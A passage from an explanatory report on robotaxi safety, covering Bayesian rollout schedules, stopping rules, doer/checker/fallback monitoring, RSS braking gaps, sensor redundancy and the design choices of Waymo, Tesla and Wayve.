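The numerator is the probability that the past and future stretches are both clean, and the denominator is the probability of the clean record so far. Since y is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. If y is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and if y is close to 1, it would probably survive the next stretch too. The worst case lies in between, where a fault is rare enough to have gone unnoticed but common enough to cause a failure soon. For P = 90% and k = 5, the worst value of y is about 0.69, and the guaranteed probability is 94%. A fleet with one million clean miles could therefore drive five million more with at most a 6% chance of a mishap.

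The prior belief needed rises with the distance the fleet wants to cover, as these values from Bishop and colleagues show.

| Further distance, as a multiple of distance driven | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean safety record provides much of the evidence needed to justify a short extension of the rollout, but the case for a hundredfold extension depends almost entirely on what the developer already believed about the system's safety.

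A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can run for another ten. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the distance driven grows with the square of time, and the horizon is only √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. A year without a mishap then supports about 17 more months. In another example, a company quadruples production after five years, and its horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover.

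Bishop and colleagues also work through an example with a small test fleet. The developer is 80% confident that the mishap rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and wants at least a 90% chance of completing each step without a mishap, which gives k = 3. It operates one car for a month, then three for a month, then nine. After 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the horizon is 39 vehicle-months, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months. The 90% doesn't apply to the first month, when there is no record and the only assurance is the developer's prior 80% confidence. Although each later step can carry a 10% risk, the risk for the whole programme stays at about 20% or less, because the cars are very unlikely to have a mishap over so short a distance unless the original belief was wrong.

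The method's assumptions are hard to meet. Nobody can credibly claim a 90% chance that a robotaxi has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest substituting a belief that the mishap rate is below some tiny bound, but then the simple formula works only for short distances, about a million kilometres in the test-fleet example. The method also assumes a constant mishap rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can violate this assumption in such models generally.

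A single mishap invalidates the safety argument. This is reasonable for a small fleet, because a crash in the first 100,000 km would be alarming in a car that should crash only once in 100 million km. But even an acceptably safe car will crash if it drives far enough. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend using the method for the whole life of a vehicle like a driverless mining truck, but only for the early months of a car on public roads.

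Those early months are when doubt matters most. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose assessors are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, they think it could fail once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Halving the doubt would halve the risk, while improving the claim to one failure in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. For a developer about to launch, an independent check of the safety argument may be worth more than another improvement to the car.

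### A worked schedule

The same reasoning can produce a schedule if the developer commits to numbers. As an invented example, suppose the evidence before launch justifies assigning a 90% probability to the car having 0.05 serious crashes per million miles and a 10% probability to it having 1. Waymo's figures imply a human rate of about 0.21, so the car would crash either about a quarter as often as human drivers or nearly five times as often. Its expected rate is 0.145, which is below the human rate, but more than two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that the car is the more dangerous one.

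After n million miles without a serious crash, the probability that the car is the dangerous one falls to:

0.1e^(−n) / [0.1e^(−n) + 0.9e^(−0.05n)]

The probability that the car is dangerous falls to about 4% after one million miles without a serious crash and 0.1% after five million. It falls quickly because a dangerous car has a 63% chance of a serious crash in its first million miles, compared with 5% for a safe one.

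The developer caps the expected number of serious crashes in each stage. With a cap of 0.145, the first stage is one million miles long. Each later stage's length in miles is the cap divided by the expected rate of serious crashes per mile at that point.

| Stage | Clean miles so far (millions) | Chance the car is dangerous | Expected serious crashes per million miles | Stage size (million miles) |
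|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.145 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.1% | 0.089 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.9% | 0.059 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.09% | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.006% | 0.050 | 2.9 |

The stages stop growing at 2.9 million miles because even the safe car has crashes, which count toward the cap. By then the developer can reasonably switch to a limit relative to human driving. Under a relative limit, it could have launched at full scale on the first day, since the car's expected rate of 0.145 serious crashes per million miles is below the human rate of 0.21. But that launch would have carried a 10% chance of deploying a fleet expected to have about 50 serious crashes over 50 million miles, compared with 10 or 11 for human drivers. Under the staged plan, if the car is dangerous, there is a 93% chance that this becomes clear before the end of the second stage.

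Weekly mileage needs a limit too. If investigators take two weeks to understand a crash and halt the service, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers another 8 million miles. If the cars are dangerous enough to have one serious crash per million miles, we would expect eight more serious crashes in those two weeks. At 50,000 miles a week, the expected number is 0.1.

The schedule considers only two possible cars, so it can miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the shared software contains a fault that strikes once in 100 million miles and kills ten people before anyone can stop the fleet. Eight million clean miles reduce this probability only from 5% to 4.6%, even though the table shows almost no remaining doubt. The cap doesn't help either, because the fault adds only 0.0005 to the expected number of crashes per million miles. Yet if the fault exists,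 the fleet will cause about ten deaths per 100 million miles, roughly nine times the human rate.

With driving as the only evidence, reducing the 5% to 1% would take 165 million miles without the fault appearing. A fleet the size of Waymo's would meet such a fault about once every six months. Early miles provide good evidence about frequent failures but almost none about rare ones, so a developer that expands quickly after a few stages without failures is relying on its engineers to have found the rare ones by other means. The developer can at least weight the cap by deaths, so that the plan would account for the fault from the beginning.

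### The case for launching early

Waiting for more evidence of safety can itself lead to deaths, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated these deaths by comparing a policy of allowing automated vehicles on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term under any conditions they explored. The long-term difference ranged from almost none to more than half a million additional deaths.

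RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, which saves an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, but only an estimated 580,000 lives are saved by 2070.

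Part of this advantage comes from the assumption that cars improve by driving, so early sales speed up learning. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Waymo's record makes this more plausible than it was in 2017, because the company achieved its reported 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes with a few thousand cars and a great deal of simulation. That figure covers only the places where Waymo chose to operate, but it suggests that the tradeoff between deploying cars early and waiting until they are nearly perfect may be less stark than the model implies.

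A bigger difficulty is that safety at launch is an assumption in the model. The user enters the initial safety level, along with assumptions about adoption and improvement (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*), but a regulator would have to measure that level. Proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles by the formula used earlier for small improvements. Waymo would need more than two centuries to drive that far at its current pace.

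Suppose a regulator approves a car it believes is 10% safer than human drivers, but there is a one-in-five chance that the car is really twice as dangerous. The expected death rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.12 times the human rate, so the approval increases deaths on average. If the regulator had required a 75% improvement, with the same chance that the car was really twice as dangerous, the expected rate would be 0.6 times the human rate. Even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths therefore has a reason to favor a demanding entry standard, because it gives some protection against error. Kalra acknowledged to RAND that researchers still had to find out how to tell when a car reaches a given level of safety.

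Kalra also warns that a backlash after a crash involving even a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. Kalra therefore thinks the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the model, deployment continues once it starts. But a company can lose its permits and public support, as General Motors' Cruise did after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. If launching two years early carries a 20% chance of a failure that sets the industry back ten years, the expected time gained is zero. A company that starts small also risks a backlash, but it has fewer chances to cause one before it learns what is wrong.

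Others object to judging safety by total deaths alone. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths may be unethical if it shifts risk from one group to another. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the cyclist beside it has not chosen to be involved. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. It also notes that robotaxis as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. In related work, Koopman and Widen require a positive risk balance but add other conditions, including limits on shifting risk to vulnerable people and on driving that would count as negligent in a human.

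Human drivers also impose risks on cyclists without their consent, so lack of consent alone can't justify keeping safer cars off the road. It is a good reason, though, to keep bystanders' risk from rising during the experimental stages. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* reports that some companies' supporters go further and claim a moral imperative to deploy. Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) likens this to pulling a lever that sacrifices one person to save five. The comparison leaves out the option of a small fleet that can show within a year or so whether the promised benefit is real.

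### Choosing where to go next

A developer also chooses where its cars drive their early miles. Driving on easy streets quickly builds a clean record but shows little about how a car would perform on hard ones, while sending a barely tested car to the hardest junction is reckless. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018) propose a compromise called Accelerated Deployment in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*.

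The study divided a month of driving data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, into 16 groups of routes and eight periods of the day, making 128 possible environments. An event counted as risky if the car was within ten feet of another road user and the gap was closing. An algorithm estimated the risk in every environment from a few initial samples, then repeated the following steps.

1. Exclude any environment where a weighted combination of its estimated risk and the model's average error exceeds a fixed limit.
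2. Among the rest, choose the one that promises to teach the most, judged by how far the model's estimate was from the observed risk or, for environments not yet visited, by how much the estimate has just changed.
3. Send the car there, observe the risk and update all the estimates.

As the average error shrinks, the algorithm may choose riskier environments. In simulated trials, it reached the required accuracy within 100 deployments, compared with 564 when it chose environments at random. The average risk per deployment was also about half as high, so total exposure to risky events was roughly a tenth as high.

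Arief and colleagues warn of "local confidence", in which the estimates look accurate because the car has stayed in familiar places. Their algorithm would have stopped after 61 deployments without the minimum of 100 they imposed. Another weakness is that the algorithm applies the same penalty for uncertainty everywhere when it excludes environments, so a street the car has visited 50 times and one it has never seen are equally acceptable if their estimated risks match. A cautious developer would want a larger penalty for the unfamiliar street. The trials relied on recorded traffic and close encounters, so they support the principle of balancing risk against learning but do not show that the algorithm would prevent crashes.

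*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) addresses the same choice for whole cities, from an insurer's point of view. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin to predict crash rates in cities with similar roads, population and human crash records. The predictions for a new service were very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 3.9 reported crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. Miami's wider interval is a reason to start with a small stage there, but it also means that the first miles would change the estimate more than in Denver. After a million miles with no crashes, Jang's median estimate for Miami would be 0.30, and after a million with three it would be 2.13. In Denver, the same results would give 0.65 and 1.76.

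The medians are unreliable. Jang's starting estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver range from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while the lowest observed rate in the four cities with data is 2.9. The estimates are probably low because they leave out the effect of Waymo's main software version, which raises the crash rate about sixfold in Jang's model. Accounting for similarity between cities also didn't improve predictions when Jang held out each of the four in turn. Jang calculates that a developer would need records from about twelve cities to reliably detect any benefit from similarity. Until then, Boston's resemblance to San Francisco is a sensible reason to try Boston sooner, but it can't replace a cautious first stage there.

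### Rules for stopping and going back

Developers should set their stopping rules before launch, because after a crash they will have strong reasons to explain it away. The simplest rule is to halt the rollout at the first serious crash. In the worked schedule, applying this rule over the first five million miles would halt the rollout of a dangerous car 99% of the time, but it would also halt that of a safe one 22% of the time.

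A better rule depends on when the crash happens. A serious crash multiplies the odds that the car is dangerous by 20, because a dangerous car crashes 20 times as often as a safe one. A crash after one million miles raises the probability that the car is dangerous from 4% to 46%, but a crash after five million raises it only from 0.1% to about 2%. If the developer halts whenever this probability exceeds 20%, it stops for one crash in the first 2.3 million miles, two in the first 5.5 million or three in the first 8.6 million. Under this rule, the developer halts a safe car about 12% of the time and a dangerous one almost always, usually at its first crash.

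The rule is a version of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it lets the developer check the record continuously. A developer that applied a separate 5% test to each week's data would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) takes another approach, an algorithm that sets a budget for harm when technology companies release new software to a growing share of users. The company decides in advance how much total harm it will accept and what probability of exceeding that amount it will allow, then divides this probability among the stages. For a 5% limit and five equal stages, each stage gets about 1%. Before each stage, the algorithm calculates the largest group that can receive the new version within these limits, which is zero if the budget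 has run out. The company can also reserve some of the budget for changes it expects to make later. A robotaxi developer could do this for its first winter or its first freeway.

Li and colleagues rely on frequent measurements and on randomly chosen users who keep the old version. Serious crashes are too rare for their main formulas, and a city has no matching set of streets to use for comparison. A developer would therefore have to set its risk limits using a more common event, such as the near misses that Koopman and Wagner want investigated. Near misses are a reliable indicator only while their relation to crashes stays the same. An update that makes the car brake later could improve the indicator by reducing hard braking while making collisions more likely.

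Some single events should stop a service regardless of its injury rate. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then drove to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. One such crash barely changes an injury rate, but it exposes a defect that the whole fleet shares. The US safety regulator also looks for specific defects, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk. A company with an excellent average safety record could still face a recall.

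A rollback plan must specify what the cars do when the developer orders a rollback. Cars that stop where they are can block an ambulance, so they should usually finish their trips and return to a depot, unless the fault makes it more dangerous to keep driving. Returning to the previous software helps only if that version doesn't have the fault. Otherwise the developer has to stop operating on the affected roads or in the affected weather, or put safety drivers back in the cars.

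The rollout plan must also specify how the service recovers after a crash. In the worked schedule, undoing the effect of one crash takes about 3.2 million clean miles, but that figure assumes the car stays the same, so it doesn't apply if engineers retrain the network to remove the fault. In the bootstrapping paper, Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate fluctuate rather than steadily fall. The developer should therefore show that the repair fixes the original failure and has not damaged anything else, then restart at a smaller stage size.

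## Designing the vehicle so that learned components can be checked

Engineers have established methods for showing that a fix to conventional software works and has broken nothing else. Most of these methods work poorly on neural networks, so developers have to plan, while still designing the car, how its learned components will be checked.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Engineers who write conventional safety software first specify what each part must do. A reviewer can then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that run that code. If a test fails, the reviewer can follow the same links back to the human error that caused it.

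Engineers have no such trail for a network that detects pedestrians. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a pedestrian. Making mathematical proofs about software easier would not solve this, because a proof needs a specification. The requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is readable, but it describes people, while the network works on pixels. An engineer can link a test image to the requirement but not to any design decision inside the network. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, calls this a traceability gap.

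The gap makes each test less informative. If conventional code passes a test at 40 and 60 km/h, an engineer can read it and confirm that nothing different happens at 50. A network that finds a pedestrian in a grey coat might miss one in a striped coat, and an engineer can't tell by reading its parameters. Engineers also know how wires, memory chips and hand-written code tend to fail, and they choose tests accordingly. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that nobody yet has a comparable theory of failure for learned components.

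Learned components can also fail in ordinary scenes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) observe in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...* that fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems have begun in situations a person would consider harmless. They therefore included uneventful images when estimating how much labelled data a direct test of perception would need. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label.

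### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, starts from a list of hazardous events. Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise the process in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Engineers rate each event by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. The ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and a higher level demands more rigorous development and more independent review. Levels tend to rise when nobody is at the wheel, because hazards become harder to avoid. For software, the standard requires written safety requirements and tests of each unit, of the units together, and of the finished program. This approach works poorly for learned components such as the pedestrian detector, although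 it works well for the brake controller.

ISO 21448, the standard for inadequate designs, covers what *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) calls functional insufficiencies. The developer must argue that these insufficiencies leave no unreasonable risk and support the argument with measures in design, testing and operation. This approach suits learned components much better, though participants in the 2024 seminar found the standard "notoriously ambiguous" about machine learning.

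ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. If a detector misses wheelchair users because few appeared in its training images, ISO 21448 already treats that as an insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on how to build a convincing safety argument for the AI component, including its training data, but the developer still has to find evidence that the argument is true.

### Where to put the check

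In a modular pipeline, engineers can test each learned part against labelled examples and inspect its output. However, a car can be unsafe even when every part scores well. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 99.9% of video frames. If the misses are scattered, each pedestrian goes undetected for only a twentieth of a second at a time, which barely affects the planner. But if the detector misses one pedestrian for two seconds straight, a car moving at 15 metres per second (34 mph) travels 30 metres towards someone it has not detected. Troubitsyna and colleagues even call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction, since safety is a property of the whole system.

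An end-to-end model gives engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect, so some developers add a separate safety layer that blocks any proposed path that breaks a rule. This layer needs a description of the surroundings, which a network that outputs only steering commands doesn't supply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also produces explicit lists of objects and road features. An onboard validation layer uses such outputs to verify each path.

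The doer/checker/fallback design extends this separation. The doer is the learned driving system. The checker examines its proposals, and a selector either passes them on or hands control to the fallback, a simpler system that brings the car to a safe stop. Aircraft have used similar arrangements for decades. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler one based on the older 747, and Jackson and colleagues describe how the simpler one keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand. The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed, so a checker that detects danger only half a second before impact is of little use.

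### One braking decision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that a checker can enforce. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The following car takes a time t to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a until then. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as B. The first three terms are the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

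Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s, 32 metres behind a van that has slowed to 12 m/s. The developer has set t to 0.5 seconds, a to 3 m/s², b to 4 m/s² and B to 8 m/s².

1. The doer predicts that the van will turn into a side street, and proposes holding the current speed.
2. The checker ignores the prediction and calculates the safe gap: 7.9 + 34.0 − 9.0, or about 33 metres. The actual gap is a metre too short, so it rejects the proposal.
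3. The selector discards the doer's command and passes control to the fallback, which brakes at 4 m/s² in its lane.
4. If the van now brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 9 metres. The robotaxi stops after about 36, which leaves a little over 5 metres between them.
5. If the van turns off as predicted, the selector can return control to the doer. If the checker keeps rejecting proposals, or the doer stops producing any, the fallback completes the stop.

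The developer must decide in advance how many rejections should end the trip. Troubitsyna and colleagues list how to handle disagreements between a monitor and a learned component as an open problem.

The result depends heavily on the settings. If the developer assumes that the robotaxi will always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap shrinks from 33 metres to 22. The shorter gap is fine on a dry road, but the car might not be able to brake that hard on a wet one. With very cautious settings, the car would brake constantly as other drivers moved into the gap ahead of it.

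RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where parked cars block the view. A checker can also reject a path that leaves the road, runs a red light, needs more grip than the tyres have, or takes the car outside its ODD. It can catch some other errors by comparing the doer's output with a stored map or with where objects were a moment ago.

### The checker trusts perception

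All of these rules assume that the description of the surroundings is correct, so the car can still hit the van even if the mathematics is flawless. If perception reports the van's speed as 15 metres per second when it is really 12, the formula gives a required gap of 28 metres and the checker approves the doer's proposal. If perception misses the van altogether, the formula cannot be applied to it.

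Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own simple perception cannot work well, because a monitor needs three properties that conflict. It should be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough not to brake without cause, and sensitive enough to prevent collisions in most conditions. In falling snow, a lidar monitor that treats every reflection as an obstacle would stop the car for snowflakes, while a crude filter might remove a motorcycle along with the snow. A filter good enough to tell them apart may be too complex to verify. RSS running on the car's full perception system is tolerant and sensitive, but engineers cannot verify the perception it depends on.

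Their alternative, certified control, requires the main system to give the monitor evidence that its intended action is safe. To continue straight ahead, it must submit lidar readings that show an unobstructed line of sight across the whole path. The sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main system can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent them. The monitor checks only that the readings are genuine and dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. This check is easy even when good readings are hard to find, as in a snowstorm. Jackson and colleagues built the system on a model race car and formally verified the lidar check. The approach is elegant for obstacles already in the path, but readings that show a clear path give little information about whether a cyclist is about to enter it.

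Waymo seems to have traded some simplicity for better judgment in its validation layer. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop" that applies physical limits and traffic laws. If learned components help decide whether a path breaks a limit, engineers have to show that those components work too. Such a layer may well prevent more crashes than a simple one, but it is harder to verify.

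### What a second channel is worth

A second channel is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Engineers could then test each system to a modest standard and claim a very high one for the pair.

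If two channels each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is approximately ρp + p². For small p, the first term dominates.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss, if each misses 1 in 10,000 | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 times |

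A correlation of 0.01 would normally count as none at all, yet it removes 99% of the benefit.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. With separate images, each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on about 1% of letters, but the measured correlation implies that both were wrong on more than 6%.

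The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks had the highest confidence, and much lower where their confidence was low. The networks therefore nearly always shared the few errors they made on high-confidence images, some of which may be mislabelled. A checker that relies on disagreement or low confidence to detect errors would miss these.

These were toy experiments from 2021, and a lidar differs from a camera far more than one small network differs from another. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting a lidar. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides, the correlation fell further, but not enough to reduce testing by the promised amount. A developer must also show that the correlation is low, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

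The same reasoning applies to a doer and its checker. Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous action once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those proposals. The vehicle then takes a dangerous action once every 10 million miles. But if 5% of the dangerous proposals come from perception errors that the checker shares, the rate rises to about once every 200,000 miles, and improving the checker's rules would hardly change it.

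Waymo's design has shared parts as well. One network fuses its camera, lidar and radar data. By Gottschalk and colleagues' reasoning, a developer has to test such a network as a single channel, however many sensors feed it. Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving so that the driving model is not "grading its own homework", but it says that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. All three could easily miss the same problems, so the company needs human reviewers and crash records that do not depend on that model.

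### Judging a monitor from its logs

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can intervene when the doer's proposal was safe (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a missed hazard). Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers would count both from a log of the monitor's decisions.

If the monitor allowed a proposal and nothing else intervened, the recording shows whether the proposal was safe. If the monitor braked, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, because the recording does not show what would have happened otherwise. Engineers must simulate the drive without the monitor's braking, including how other road users would have reacted. In an invented log, a car closes on an object at about 7 metres per second. The monitor intervenes needlessly at 22.4 metres, then wrongly allows the car to continue at 20.9 metres. A coarse log would record both decisions as failures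 without distinguishing the needless intervention from the missed one.

Salako and Muhammad calculated what such a log can support, using conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the mileage calculations. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in 9 billion decisions. Until the monitor makes an error, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the types of error. If the first error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the earlier claim with a coarse log, and about 10 trillion with a log that identifies the error.

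For a fleet of 4,000 cars driving continuously, at ten decisions a second, that is the difference between three days and eight years.

Better information makes the assessor more pessimistic because it changes the worst case. Suppose the error was a missed hazard. The assessor may have believed that a good monitor rarely errs, without having a view on which errors it makes. In the worst case, almost all of a good monitor's errors would be false alarms, so a missed hazard is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. A log that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error hides that possibility. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one kind of error, a single error of that kind reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of correct operation restores it.

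Salako and Muhammad warn that coarse logs can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when the assessor uses a conservative method. If the types of error are unknown, they recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

The thousandfold difference depends partly on the example, in which either type of error could be as rare as one in 10¹⁵ decisions. The calculation also counts a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally bad, assumes that the labels are correct, and does not convert errors per decision into crashes per mile. It treats decisions as independent, although two decisions a tenth of a second apart concern nearly the same scene. Even without the calculation, a developer can see that the coarse log is the same for a monitor with four false alarms and one with four missed pedestrians, though only the first should be on the road.

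### Giving a new component control

Developers can introduce a new learned component in steps. In shadow mode, the component runs in the car on live sensor data, but its output goes only to a log. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers also replay recorded drives through a new version of the driving model and rank its proposed paths for safety and comfort.

Shadow mode suits a new checker better than a new planner. A silent checker doesn't alter what happens next, so the recording shows which of its warnings were right, as long as nobody else intervenes. A silent planner is harder to judge because, if it would have pulled out at a junction two seconds before the human did, the log can't show whether the oncoming driver would have braked. Waymo compares this kind of replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to the car.

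The developer can next give the component restricted authority, so that its mistakes do little harm or another part can overrule it. A new checker might at first only slow the car gently, because a false emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision. A new planner might drive only on a few low-speed streets, with the existing checker still in place. Troubitsyna and colleagues similarly suggest starting with learned components in less critical functions and learning from the experience. Waymo permanently restricts its vision-language model, which combines image recognition with broad general knowledge, to supplying hints. The model can recognise a burning vehicle and prompt the car to take another route, but Waymo considers it too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car by itself.

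A component with full authority acts throughout the ODD. Before granting that authority, the developer should have separate counts of false alarms and missed hazards for each type of road. It should also retest the old checker with the new planner. A checker that caught 99.9% of the old planner's dangerous proposals may catch a smaller share of the new planner's, which may be fewer but more unusual.

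### Waymo against Tesla and Wayve

Waymo, Tesla and the London company Wayve disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and its validation layer. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates.

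Waymo says its data from 200 million miles of driving clearly shows that cameras are not enough. But Waymo drove those miles with all three kinds of sensor, so the data shows that the combination works but not how a car with only cameras would have done. Thirumalai's more relevant evidence is that the system's view of the road became much worse when Waymo removed sensors during training, though he gave no figures. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record.

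Tesla relies on eight cameras to observe the road. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the old modular software was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as Tesla's.

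Tesla calls its learned driving "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" on its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the company published the full evidence around the beginning of September 2026. One exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic, which a strict checker would forbid. People drive this way, and it may sometimes be safer, but a developer that wants to allow it has to write a more complicated rule or leave the rule out.

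Tesla also objects to judging the product by its manoeuvres alone, because the supervising driver is part of the safety design. This is reasonable for a Level 2 system, but the driver is then both checker and fallback, so the dashboard's collision rates cannot measure how safe the network would be without a driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after four reported crashes in poor visibility, and noted that the system relies exclusively on cameras to respond to the road ahead.

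Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that the company builds a single network that takes in sensor data and produces driving actions. IoT Insider reports that Wayve began supervised rides through Uber in London in 2026, using a system that relies less on detailed maps and hand-coded rules than older systems do. The company's funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, describes a platform that will extend from hands-off driver assistance to Level 4.

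Yet Wayve has never proposed leaving the network unchecked. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the company's case for learned driving, calls for interpretable safety methods to guard against specific failures and a simpler system to halt the car when the network is too uncertain. This design is close to doer/checker/fallback. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in a more recent Wayve diagram, but no details of how it works.

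Understanding AI concludes that the three companies differ less than their marketing implies. This seems right about training, since all three train large networks end to end, although Waymo's network keeps separate modules.

The difference in sensors is more serious. If a car has only cameras, any onboard checker has to rely on them too, so glare or fog can mislead the checker and the doer at the same time. Better training might make such cases rare enough, but Tesla would have to demonstrate that without relying on a driver. Wayve, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that its emergency subsystem could use data from other kinds of sensor.

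## Testing in simulation and on closed tracks

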